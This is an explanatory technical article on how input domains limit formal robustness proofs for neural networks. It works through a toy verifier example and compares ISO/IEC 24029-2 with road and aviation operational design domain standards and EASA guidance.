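# Input domains and operational design domains in formal robustness claims for neural networks

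## What does a formal robustness claim say, and where does it apply?

A formal robustness claim about a neural network is a mathematical statement that the network's output meets a given condition for every input in a given set. Neural networks learn their behaviour from examples, and engineers want to use them to advise pilots, read road signs and predict when an engine part will wear out. Testing covers only a finite number of inputs, so it can miss failures. For example, pixel changes that no human would notice can change the output of even very accurate image classifiers. A proof covers every input in its set, but somebody has to choose that set, and the proof is only useful if the set matches the conditions in which the network will work. Safety standards for road vehicles and aircraft have developers declare those conditions as an operational design domain (ODD), which may not match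 the set used in the proof.

For the purposes of proof, a network is a function $f$ that turns a list of numbers (pixel values, say, or speeds and angles) into another list of numbers, such as one score per class. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the verification problem as the question whether

$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)).$$

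Here $P$ is the precondition, a constraint on the inputs, and $Q$ is the postcondition, a constraint on the outputs. The inputs that satisfy $P$ make up the input domain $D$, so the formula means "for every $x$ in $D$, $f(x)$ satisfies $Q$". The oldest benchmark in the field comes from ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that recommend turns to help an aircraft avoid collisions. The benchmark's Property 3 requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. In the formal version, $D$ is defined by an interval for each of five measurements of distance, angle and speed, and $Q$ rules out one of the five possible advisories.

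### What a verifier returns

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use a network small enough to check by hand:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z).$$

A threshold $t$ turns the network $f$ into a classifier, where a score above $t$ means "alarm" and any other score means "clear". Suppose the inputs are two sensor readings, and readings between 0 and 1 are normal. The designer wants no false alarms, so the input domain $D$ is the square $[0,1]\times[0,1]$ and the required property $Q$ is $f(x)\le t$. The designer gets $D$ from knowledge of the sensors and $Q$ from the purpose of the alarm, not from the network.

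A verifier propagates the whole square $D$ through the network instead of single points. The sum $x_1+x_2$ ranges from 0 to 2, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The difference $x_1-x_2$ ranges from −1 to 1, and the ReLU has a kink at zero that a linear description cannot represent exactly. The method of Athavale and colleagues encloses the kink in a slightly larger region, which loosens the output bounds to 0 and 3. The true range is 0 to 2, because $f$ equals $2x_1$ where $x_1\ge x_2$ and $x_1+x_2$ elsewhere.

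The verifier's result depends on the threshold. With $t=3$, the rough bound is enough, and the verifier returns a proof. With $t=1.5$, the input $(1,0)$ scores 2, and the verifier returns it as a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network. With $t=2.5$, the property is true but the bound of 3 is too loose to prove it, so the first pass is inconclusive. The verifier can then split the square along the line $x_1=x_2$. The network is linear on each half, with a maximum of 2, which proves the property. Most leading tools use this strategy, called branch and bound. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes the three outcomes as 1, −1 and 0, with 0 for an inconclusive run.

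On larger networks, the splitting often runs past the time limit, and an inconclusive run is not evidence for or against the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,373 problems in the main track. The winning tool proved 1,982 properties, found counterexamples to 1,182, and gave no correct answer on the other 209. These proportions don't apply to everyday use, because several contributors had filtered out the easy problems beforehand.

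### Local, global and closed-loop properties

Most published claims concern local robustness. The engineer picks a sample input $x_0$ and a radius $\varepsilon$. $D$ is then the set of inputs within $\varepsilon$ of $x_0$, and $Q$ is the property that the class stays the same. In the toy network with $t=1.5$, the input $(0.5,0.5)$ scores 1, and changing each reading by up to 0.1 never raises the score above 1.2, so the answer "clear" is locally robust there. Real radii are also small. One competition benchmark varies the position of an indoor camera by a hundredth of a millimetre. Designers would like to know about all the relevant neighbourhoods, but *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) observes that most verifiers check them one by one. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, doubt that such results support any safety claim, because the neighbourhoods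 are arbitrary and nobody can list in advance every point that will need one. Their objection is strong against treating local robustness as a guarantee about operation, but weaker against using it to measure how sensitive a network is.

Global robustness drops the sample point and compares every pair of nearby inputs. In its simplest form it requires that any two inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other get the same class. Athavale and colleagues point out that no classifier with more than one answer can satisfy this, because two inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close together: with $t=1.5$, the toy network answers "clear" at $(0.75,0)$ and "alarm" at $(0.76,0)$. They therefore count a change of class only if the network is confident about both inputs. If it labels a picture "dog" with 95% confidence and a slightly altered copy "cat" with 60%, and the system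 rejects anything below 80%, the change does no harm. Proving this kind of property requires reasoning about two runs of the network at once, which takes a lot of computation. The earlier tool they compare against handled 15 ReLU neurons, while theirs handles up to 500. Even a global claim has a domain that somebody chose. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), for example, defines the property over a box with a lower and an upper limit in every dimension.

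All of these are open-loop properties: they concern only the network's output. A closed-loop property concerns the network together with the physical system it controls, over many time steps, for example that a car keeps a safe distance for the next ten seconds. *Closing the Loop* (2026) lists what the engineer must specify for such a claim to be meaningful: the initial states, the equations of motion, the admissible disturbances, the controller, the time step and the number of steps, the goal states, and the unsafe states at each step. A reach property requires every trajectory to arrive at the goal, and an avoid property requires every trajectory to stay clear of the unsafe states. After the first step, the physics determines the network's inputs, so the engineer no longer chooses them directly. The claim therefore does not cover a car with weaker brakes than the equations assume, or one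 that starts closer to the car in front than the initial states allow.

### Inputs outside the domain

An implication with a false premise is always true. For an input outside $D$, $P(x)$ is false, so "$P(x)$ implies $Q(f(x))$" is true whatever the network computes, and the claim gives no information about the network's output there. *MUC-G4* (2025), a paper on verifying compressed networks, describes the same point in terms of the solver, which searches for an input that satisfies $P$ and whose output violates $Q$. An input that fails $P$ cannot be a counterexample, however bad its output.

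The toy network with $t=2.5$ provably never raises an alarm on normal readings. The slightly abnormal reading $(1.1,0)$ scores 2.2, which is "clear", while $(1.3,0)$ scores 2.6, which is an alarm. At $(-2,-2)$, where both sensors have presumably failed, the score is 0, which is also "clear". The proof covers only normal readings, so it does not determine any of these three results. A designer who wants assurance that the alarm sounds for abnormal readings needs a second property with a different $D$. Any conclusion about inputs just outside the normal range requires a further fact about the network, such as a limit on how fast its output can change.

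In the extreme case, $D$ is empty. If an engineer swaps the lower and upper limits of one measurement by mistake, no input satisfies the precondition. Every network then satisfies every property, so the verdict "proved" is logically correct but worthless.

The boundary of $D$ is exact, and the competition's organisers found that they had to treat it that way. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that met the constraints to within a small numerical tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the problem, because one tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly refuted the widened one. Since 2026, a counterexample has had to lie inside the input set with no tolerance.

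### Four sets of inputs

Anyone who applies such a proof to a real system has to keep four sets apart.

The largest set, the input domain, contains every input the software can accept. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) gives the example of 256 by 256 greyscale images with 8 bits per pixel. The number of such images has more than 157,000 digits, and almost all of them look like static. The declared operating domain is the subset of inputs that can arise under the conditions for which the developer designed the system. The verified domain is the part of the input domain over which a proof exists. The inputs met in service include those sent by broken hardware and attackers. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* treats a fly on a camera lens as an environmental effect within the operating domain and a crack in the lens as a failure outside it, though the network may receive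 images of both.

Even the declared domain can be hard to define as a set of inputs. Developers usually state it in terms of weather, place or speed, while the network receives pixels. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) worked on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, they note that limits on the whole system do not always correspond to limits in the data.

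The verified domain is very often smaller than the declared one. For example, a home heating controller might be sold for outdoor temperatures from −20 to 40 °C but have proofs only for 0 to 25 °C. At −10 °C it is operating within its declared domain, but only testing supports its behaviour there. Such gaps are common in research. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that properties written by hand typically leave large parts of the input space unverified. One of the competition's benchmarks covers an entire bounded state space, which its contributors present as unusual. They write that most other benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, cover only small neighbourhoods of data samples or part of the state space.

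A declared domain can also be smaller than the range of inputs the system meets. Suppose a car has a sign reader verified for German roads, and someone drives it in England. The proofs about German signs do not apply there, however complete they are, and more verification over the same domain would not help. In ordinary programming, the caller of a function with a precondition must make sure that the precondition holds. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) places the corresponding duty on the pre-processing and the wider system architecture, which must assure that the learned component receives only inputs consistent with its defined input space.

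In other cases the verified domain contains inputs that cannot occur. Boxes are convenient for verifiers, but a box limits each quantity separately and so ignores how the quantities are related. A box for a weather network that allows temperatures from −20 to 35 °C and snowfall from 0 to 10 centimetres an hour includes heavy snow at 35 °C. A proof over that box is valid and covers more than anyone needs. But if the verifier finds a counterexample among the impossible inputs, the developer must work out whether it matters, and may end up retraining a sound network over a case that will never arise. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) checked a property of handwritten-digit classifiers over all possible inputs and found that the counterexamples were often random noise. It then used a second network, trained to reconstruct real digits, to restrict the search to realistic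 images, and got counterexamples that made sense. The precondition then depends on the second network, which may itself misjudge which images are realistic.

### Why engineers limit the domain

The simplest reason to restrict the input domain is that some inputs have no correct output. A classifier of handwritten digits will assign a digit to a picture of static, but no digit is correct, so nobody can write down a $Q$ for it. Cordeiro and colleagues say there is "no reason to require any particular behaviour" from the network on inputs that never arise in normal operation. Ideally, verification would cover every reasonable input. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) considers this ideal but finds no usable definition of a reasonable input to a digit classifier, so it uses neighbourhoods of test images instead.

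Verification must also be tractable. In the toy network, one neuron's range crossed zero, so the verifier had to examine two cases. With $k$ such neurons there can be $2^k$ cases, and a wider domain tends to make more neurons' ranges cross zero. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge in practice. In closed-loop analysis, the computation required also grows steeply with the number of state variables, which *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls the curse of dimensionality.

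Finally, computing time can limit what is proved. One contributor to the 2026 competition ran the eventual winning tool on 60,000 local robustness properties of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The tool reached no verdict on 2,994 of them, which together took about 35 days of running time. A developer who gets no verdict can shrink $D$ until the proof succeeds. This is legitimate provided that the declared domain shrinks too, or that the developer reports the gap and covers it with other evidence.

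## What does ISO/IEC 24029-2 require of the input domain?

ISO/IEC 24029-2, the international standard on formal proofs of robustness, requires developers to describe the input domain using clearly defined attributes and to state the domain on which they checked a stability property. It recommends, but does not require, that the domain be adequate for the task and that the training data resemble the data the network receives in use.

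ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), the second part of a series, covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods. A joint committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, prepared it. As in other ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. A developer must meet every requirement to claim conformity but can depart from recommendations.

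### Inputs described by their environment

Clause 3 defines a domain as a "set of possible inputs to a neural network characterized by attributes of the environment". The inputs might be pixels, and the attributes the lighting or the angle of a face. The definition relies on the attributes to identify which inputs belong to the domain, and for a camera, someone has to work out how they can do this.

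The standard gives the example of a system that captures faces, which must measure at least 40 by 40 pixels. Detection typically requires more than 70% of the face to be visible, and the system handles partial occlusion "to some extent". It can detect half-profile faces if most of the features are visible, but less accurately. It works best with the camera level with the face, and performance degrades when the view is more than 30 degrees above or 20 degrees below straight on.

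A verifier could not use this description as a precondition, because a proof needs a formula and only the size limit is a clear yes-or-no test. A face that is 65% visible may or may not belong to the domain, because detection only "typically" needs 70%, and the two angles mark where performance starts to fall rather than where the domain ends. The remark about half-profile faces concerns the output, so in a formal property it would go into the postcondition. The description is still consistent with the standard's definition of an attribute, which includes qualities that a person can judge by eye.

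### One requirement and two recommendations

Clause 5.2 has one requirement, that a set of clearly defined attributes shall determine the domain. This wording is firmer than in ISO/IEC's 2022 draft, where a domain "needs to be" determined in this way "to be of practical use". The clause also recommends that the specification of the domain be sufficient for the system to do its task as intended, that the training data be representative of the data expected in use, and that the attributes be bounded in the robustness specification.

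Suppose a firm builds a road-sign reader and defines its domain as signs at least 40 pixels high, in dry weather, with the sun at least 20 degrees above the horizon. These attributes are clear, so the domain meets the requirement. But in Stockholm the sun stays below 20 degrees throughout November, December and January. If the firm sells the reader there for year-round use, it departs from the recommendation on sufficiency but still meets the requirement.

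Following the recommendation on training data does not affect whether a proof is valid, because a verifier analyzes the network after training. Representative data matter for everything the proof leaves out, such as accuracy on inputs that no proof covers.

Developers can also use attributes to generate new inputs from an existing one. In one of the standard's examples, the network correctly classifies an image as a car, and the property requires the same label for every rotation of that image by up to 5 degrees. The attribute is the angle of rotation, and the 5-degree limit defines a set that a verifier can check.

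### What a result must state about its domain

Clause 5 describes four kinds of robustness property, each with a criterion for checking it. It calls for a statement of the domain more firmly for some kinds than for others.

| Property | What it concerns | What the criterion states | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Whether the output stays the same | The range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property | shall |
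| Sensitivity | How much the output varies | The domain and the thresholds | shall |
| Relevance | Which inputs influence the output most | The domain and the expected results, or at least a method for evaluating them | should |
| Reachability | Which states a system can reach over many steps | The initial states from which the property holds | should |

Stability is closest to the robustness claims described so far. A stability criterion must hold throughout its domain, so good results on a training or validation dataset, however large, do not satisfy it.

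The word "domain" has a narrower sense here than in clause 5.2, where it means the whole range of conditions in which the network is meant to work. According to the standard, a stability criterion suits a domain where the developer already knows that the expected answers are similar. The full domain of a digit reader contains all ten digits, and a reader that gave them all the same label would be stable but useless. The developer therefore has to pick out regions that each have one right answer and check them separately. Because the standard uses "domain" in both senses, a report that a network is "stable on its domain" could refer to one such region or to the whole range.

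The developer can ask about stability in a closed form or an open-ended one. The standard's examples are "is the variation under this threshold?" for the closed form and "what is the largest stable domain?" for the open-ended one. For the toy alarm from the previous section, with the threshold at 1.5, the local robustness check around $(0.5,0.5)$ was a closed question because it fixed the radius at 0.1. The open-ended question is how far the readings can move before the answer changes. If both rise by $r$, the score is $1+2r$, which reaches 1.5 at $r=0.25$. No other change of that size gives a higher score, so the largest stable square around this point runs from 0.25 to 0.75 in each reading.

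Most verifiers can only check whether a property holds for a given radius, so a developer would find that limit by repeated trial. For example, a radius of 0.5 might produce a counterexample, 0.25 a proof, and 0.375 another counterexample. If some runs are inconclusive, the search gives only a radius that is proven safe, and the true limit may be larger.

"Largest" also depends on the shapes that the developer allows. Within the normal range of 0 to 1, the alarm stays "clear" on the square where both readings are at most 0.75, and on the rectangle where the first reading is at most 0.5 and the second is at most 1. Neither shape contains the other, and neither can be enlarged without including inputs that trigger the alarm. The standard's clause on stability gives no measure of size for deciding which is larger. More importantly, the domain found by answering an open-ended question depends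 on the network's behaviour, not on the conditions of use. The developer still has to compare the domain with those conditions, and even the largest stable domain may be too small to cover them.

### Comparing two networks

ISO/IEC 24029-2 allows a developer to use a stability criterion to compare networks only if the networks perform the same task and the criterion covers the same domain and proves the same objective for each. The same three requirements apply to the sensitivity and relevance criteria.

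The condition on the domain is needed because a property that holds on a set also holds on every subset, so anyone can make a property easier to prove by shrinking the set. Say one supplier proves that its sign reader is stable under rotations of up to 2 degrees, while a rival tries to prove the same for its own reader up to 5 degrees and finds a counterexample at 4.9. Judged only by whether the proof succeeded, the first reader looks better, though it might fail at 3 degrees. The comparison becomes fair once both suppliers check the same range.

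Suppliers can sometimes meet the condition by restating existing results for a smaller domain, without running anything again. For example, if the first reader had a proof of stability up to 5 degrees and the second had a counterexample at 1.5, the first would also be stable up to 2 degrees and the second would not.

Two claims with the same radius can also cover different domains. Many networks receive pixel values rescaled from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1. For these networks, a radius of 0.1 allows a change of about 25 grey levels, while for a network that takes the original values it allows a tenth of one level. Defining the domain by attributes of the scene or the original image, as the standard does, helps to avoid treating such claims as equivalent.

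### When is a domain "bounded"?

ISO/IEC 24029-2 defines a bounded domain as a set containing a finite number of objects. In mathematics, a set of points is bounded if it fits inside some region of finite size. The square $[0,1]\times[0,1]$ is bounded in the mathematical sense, but it contains infinitely many points. Read literally, the standard therefore counts any ordinary box of real numbers as unbounded. The committee seems to have intended this, because it revised a note in the 2022 ISO/IEC draft that the number of objects in an unbounded domain "can be" infinite, changing "can be" to "is" in the published version.

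On a computer, the same square contains a finite number of points. There are about 1.07 billion 32-bit floating-point numbers from 0 to 1, so the toy alarm has roughly $1.1\times10^{18}$ possible pairs of normal readings. The floating-point version of the square is therefore bounded in the standard's sense.

This makes almost no difference under clause 5, which requires a domain of bounded *objects*, meaning objects that a finite number of attributes can represent. A pair of real numbers qualifies because it has two attributes. A note to the definition of "domain" also allows the domain itself to be unbounded, so a box of real numbers conforms.

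A finite domain can still be hard to check. The toy alarm has only two inputs, yet a computer that ran it a billion times a second would need about 36 years to try every pair of values. ISO/IEC's original proposal for the standard justified formal methods on the grounds that nobody can test every input, either because there are too many or because the domain is open and hard to confine. A verifier instead needs a lower and an upper limit on each quantity. This is presumably what the standard means by "bounded attributes", which it does not define.

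A proof in real arithmetic covers every floating-point input in the box, but the deployed network rounds its intermediate results, so its output can differ slightly from the output in the proof. A property that holds in the proof by a very small margin could therefore fail in the deployed network.

### Where single inputs have no meaning

Clause 5.1 of ISO/IEC 24029-2 distinguishes systems whose individual inputs have a meaning from systems whose inputs do not. Its example of the first kind is air traffic collision avoidance, the task of the ACAS Xu networks. For such a system, a developer can define a global property by giving the valid values of each input expected in service, because a distance or a speed has a physical range that an engineer can look up. Where individual inputs have no meaning of their own, the standard describes setting meaningful limits as "more challenging".

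In a photograph, for example, any pixel can take any of its 256 grey levels, so limits on individual pixels cannot be used to distinguish photographs from static.

For such cases, ISO/IEC 24029-2 offers two partial answers. The first is to check a local property around a test image, though the standard states that this guarantee does not extend to other images in the dataset. The second is to check "relevant proxy specifications" that stand in for changes in the environment. Rotating an image by up to 5 degrees, for example, might stand in for a tilted camera. The clause gives no test of relevance, and if the proxy is weak, a correct proof about rotated images would not show how the network behaves when the camera tilts. The requirement for clearly defined attributes is therefore easy to meet for a network that takes five physical measurements, but much harder to turn into a useful precondition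 for one that takes pixels.

### The domain after development

Clause 7 covers the network's life cycle, and two of its headings concern the domain. "Covering parts of the input domain" (7.3.2) falls under verification and validation, and "Robustness on a domain of operation" (7.5.2) falls under operation and monitoring. Clause 3 does not define "input domain" or "domain of operation" as separate terms.

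The domain is worth rechecking once a system is in use, because operating conditions can change. *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an ISO/IEC draft on verifying and validating AI systems, gives the example of self-driving cars. Developers have tested them in mostly human-driven traffic, which changes as more self-driving cars join it.

The third part of the 24029 series, on statistical methods, covers the same stages in detail, but ISO/IEC lists it as under development, so its wording may change. The vote on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's entry in the Serbian standards catalogue.

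The draft text, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), describes a domain as a subset of the inputs a system could theoretically receive, chosen by meaningful criteria. This is clearer than the definition in Part 2 because it separates what the software can accept from what the developer designed it for. The draft then distinguishes robustness inside the domain from robustness outside it. For a speech recogniser designed for the German spoken in Germany, a poor microphone or background speech is an in-domain difficulty, while Austrian German is outside the domain. A developer may test the recogniser on Austrian German without claiming to support it, so that users know what to expect.

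The draft requires an organisation to document the intended domain and its attributes, and to state whether it is assessing robustness inside or outside that domain. During validation, the organisation must cover the domain "as much as possible" with complete and representative data. The draft sets no figure for coverage, but it makes representative test data mandatory, whereas Part 2 only recommends representative training data. Once the system is in service, the organisation must regularly collect data that represent the system's actual use and check them against the same thresholds as before, to find out whether the domain of use is still compatible with the validated one.

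ISO/IEC also treats a change in proportions as a robustness concern, which a domain defined only as a set of inputs does not capture. In the draft's example, the developer expects equal numbers of male and female speakers, but 80% of the actual speakers are men. If the recogniser gets 98% of women's sentences right and 90% of men's, its overall accuracy falls from 94% to 91.6%, although every sentence lies inside the intended set. A proof about every input in that set would be unaffected, because it does not depend on how often each input occurs. The draft classifies such changes inconsistently. It first places them under robustness outside the domain and later discusses shifts in distribution under the in-domain heading.

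## How do road and aviation standards define an operational design domain?

Road standards define an operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions for which developers designed an automated driving function, and they describe those conditions by the road, the weather and the traffic. European aviation guidance defines an operational domain (OD) for the whole system and a more detailed ODD for the part that contains the learned model. ISO/IEC 24029-2 requires clearly defined attributes but leaves the choice to the developer, who can look to the road and aviation standards for a list. However, those standards describe conditions in the world rather than the set of network inputs that a verifier needs.

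### Road vehicles

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from the car industry. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines it in J3016, which sets out the levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. In the 2021 edition, an ODD is the set of operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is designed to function. These can include weather, geography, time of day, and whether certain kinds of traffic or road are present. One car can therefore have several ODDs. For example, a feature that drives within a lane might be designed for dry motorways in daylight, and a parking feature for car parks. Only a level 5 feature has no such limits, because it must cope with any road conditions that a human driver could manage.

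J3016 doesn't list the attributes that a developer should consider. The British standards body BSI published such a list in 2020 as PAS 1883, and the international standard ISO 34503 followed in 2023. Both divide the attributes into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements.

| Class | What it covers | Attributes with a unit | Attributes without a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | The road and its fixed surroundings | Lane width (m), gradient (%) | Type of junction, presence of a tunnel |
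| Environmental conditions | Weather, light and connectivity | Rainfall (mm/h), wind speed (m/s), illuminance (lux) | Availability of satellite positioning |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users and the vehicle itself | Vehicle speed (km/h) | Kinds of road user present |

A shared list makes omissions easier to notice, since a developer working through it has to decide, for example, whether the feature handles tunnels. It also encourages developers to set limits that an instrument can check. A limit such as "rainfall of at most 10 mm/h" is either met or not, unlike the face-capture system's ability to handle partial occlusion "to some extent".

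Two companies can use the same list and still write descriptions that a program cannot compare. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) cites one proposed remedy, a language of structured English sentences, built on a formal model, that both people and programs can read. OpenODD, a project of the automotive standards association ASAM, aims to provide a common machine-readable format so that different tools can exchange an ODD and check test scenarios against it. For example, an ODD might allow rainfall up to 10 mm/h and speeds up to 120 km/h, but require a dry road above 80 km/h. A program could then reject a test at 100 km/h in light rain, even though the speed and the rainfall are each within their own limits.

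Road developers use the ODD largely to choose test scenarios. A scenario combines conditions from the ODD with events, such as a lorry pulling in 20 metres ahead of the car on a wet motorway. Kaakai and colleagues describe related work in which researchers split an ODD into small pieces called μODDs, set limits on the safety-relevant quantities in each piece, and tie each piece to its own validation tests.

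### An operational domain and a finer ODD

Aircraft engineers recorded operating conditions long before aircraft used neural networks, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considers this practice too informal for systems that learn from data. In the second issue of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA therefore asks for a formal operational domain (OD) for the whole system. It also asks for a separate operational design domain (ODD) for the AI/ML constituent (the learned model with its pre- and post-processing), because the OD lacks the detail developers need when they collect training data.

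The applicant, usually the company seeking approval, defines the OD as part of a concept of operations, which sets out who will use the system, for which tasks, and under what conditions, including situations in which the system performs below expectations. The applicant then defines the parameters of the constituent's ODD and traces each one to its counterpart in the OD, if it has one. For example, a camera's ODD may need limits on brightness, contrast and blur from vibration, none of which would normally appear in a description of the aircraft's operations.

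EASA adapted its definition of an ODD from J3016, replacing the driving automation system with the AI/ML constituent. Under EASA's definition, which is more quantitative, an ODD gives the range and distribution of each operating parameter and accounts for dependencies between parameters.

A range in the ODD can be narrower than the matching range in the OD. For instance, a landing aid might have an OD that includes visibility down to one kilometre, while the ODD of its camera-based constituent only goes down to three kilometres. According to EASA, this limits the design to conditions where the model meets its requirements. The rest of the system, or the pilot, must then handle visibility between one and three kilometres. In exceptional cases, a range in the ODD can be wider than in the OD, if this improves the model's performance. A developer might include approaches slightly steeper than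 any the aircraft will fly, so that the model is trained on examples from both sides of the real limit.

EASA expects developers to refine the ODD repeatedly and lets them stop once the model or the constituent reaches a required level of performance. A developer can therefore narrow the ODD until the model performs well enough, much as someone running a verifier can shrink the input domain until a proof succeeds. Tracing parameters to the OD helps guard against this, because anyone can compare the two ranges and see what the developer removed.

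Dependencies between parameters matter at both levels. An airliner can fly at 38,000 feet or at Mach 0.3 (three-tenths of the speed of sound), but not both at once, because the air there is too thin to support it at that speed. Separate limits on altitude and speed would allow this impossible combination, just as the box for the weather network allowed heavy snow at 35 °C. EASA therefore lets the range of one parameter depend on the value or range of another.

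EASA also expects experts to review the ODD's parameters, ranges and dependencies for correctness and completeness. The reviewers should include people who know how to develop the constituent and people who know how it fits into the wider system. Such a review is sensible, but it makes the domain's completeness depend on expert judgement, even when the proof over that domain is fully formal.

### The state of the aviation rules in late 2026

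The Concept Paper is not binding. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives that companies and authorities can apply until formal rules exist. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) bases the rulemaking on Issue 2 of the paper, so the two-level scheme is likely to be the starting point for the rules.

The first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers data-driven AI and includes guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The specifications are not tied to one branch of aviation, and EASA plans to adopt them in 2027.

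A second proposal is expected to adapt the rules to individual branches of aviation, such as aircraft certification and air traffic management. The rulemaking documents also call these branches "domains", a use unrelated to operating conditions. EASA planned to consult on this proposal in the first quarter of 2026 and to hold a further consultation, on branches such as aerodromes, in the last quarter. The second proposal seems to be late. In a September paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists NPA 2025-07 among its recent publications but no successor. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that same month that the agency was still "moving toward domain-specific requirements".

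The same conference paper shows how EASA wants other authorities to use a declared domain. It describes AI assurance partly as evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain", and suggests that regulators ask applicants where that domain's boundaries lie and what the system should not be used for.

EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the Concept Paper on 3 June and took comments until 12 August. Issue 2 covers only models that are trained by supervised or unsupervised learning and operate under human oversight. The proposed issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

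In parallel, SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation equipment standards, are drafting a single industry standard under two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition applies only to models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed after training. It also excludes the most critical functions by going no higher than development assurance level C. The levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure has no effect on safety.

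SAE members submitted about 1,800 comments in a ballot that ended in April 2025. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but the date has slipped. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December, and a companion document of worked use cases with a target of mid-2027. A developer in late 2026 therefore has detailed guidance on how to define an ODD but no finished aviation standard to certify against.

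### Separate domains for the constituent and the model

Kaakai and colleagues, who work at organizations including Thales, Airbus and NASA, give the most detailed public account of the thinking behind the draft in a 2023 paper. They call their approach one of the cornerstones of the future standard. They argue that aviation cannot adopt the car industry's guidance unchanged, because aviation has different regulators, stricter assurance requirements and established engineering practices that any new standard has to fit.

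Kaakai and colleagues start with an OD for the whole product. They divide it as engineers already divide a product's requirements among its systems, subsystems and components, so each layer gets its own ODD. The AI/ML constituent has one ODD, and each model inside it has its own, which is often smaller.

Three groups of parameters typically describe a domain. Environmental parameters, such as air temperature or dust, describe conditions outside the aircraft. Operational parameters, such as altitude and pitch angle, describe the aircraft itself. System health parameters define whether the function must still work when, for example, a sensor has failed or a control surface is damaged. ISO/IEC 24029-2 defines a domain by attributes of the environment, so a developer who followed its definition literally could easily overlook system health parameters.

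The paper's worked example is a learned function used during take-off. The constituent's specified domain runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The lower altitude limit covers the few airfields, such as the one at Masada near the Dead Sea, that lie more than 1,000 feet below sea level. But the developers have too little take-off data from such places to train a model, so they restrict the model to altitudes of 0 feet and above. The model's domain therefore excludes a take-off from Masada, even though the constituent's domain includes it.

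Another part of the constituent has to handle that take-off, for example by detecting that the altitude is below zero and keeping the reading away from the model. Kaakai and colleagues make the constituent responsible for data inside its own domain but outside the model's, and the surrounding subsystem responsible for data outside the constituent's domain. This makes clear where responsibility lies for ensuring, as noted earlier, that a learned component receives only inputs that satisfy its precondition.

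The specified domain can also be wrong. Heavy aircraft, such as freighters, often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Either the designers meant to exclude them, or they missed a requirement and will discover it in service. If they missed it, the domain as operated extends to Mach 0.5, and a take-off at Mach 0.45 looks like an invalid input even though the system must handle it. A proof up to Mach 0.4 would still be correct but would not cover that take-off.

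Kaakai and colleagues then sort data by their position relative to a domain.

| Category | Meaning | Take-off example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | In the interior of the domain and correct | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | On the boundary, with exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft, for the model |
| Corner case | Several parameters at their limits at once | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft, for the model |
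| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft, for the model |
| Inlier | Apparently inside the domain, but only because of a data error | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft, recorded as 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside the domain as written, but outside it if the description were complete | A take-off in unusually warm air |

The paper's formal definition of a corner case requires only "at least one" parameter at its limit, so every edge case would also be a corner case. The paper's examples and later discussion use two or more parameters at their limits, and the table follows that usage.

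A data point's category depends on whether it is compared with the model's domain or the constituent's. Mach 0.1 at 0 feet is an edge case for the model, whose domain stops at sea level, but an interior point for the constituent, whose domain extends down to −1,300 feet. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is an outlier for the model and a corner case for the constituent. A test report that claims to cover the edge cases therefore needs to state which domain it used.

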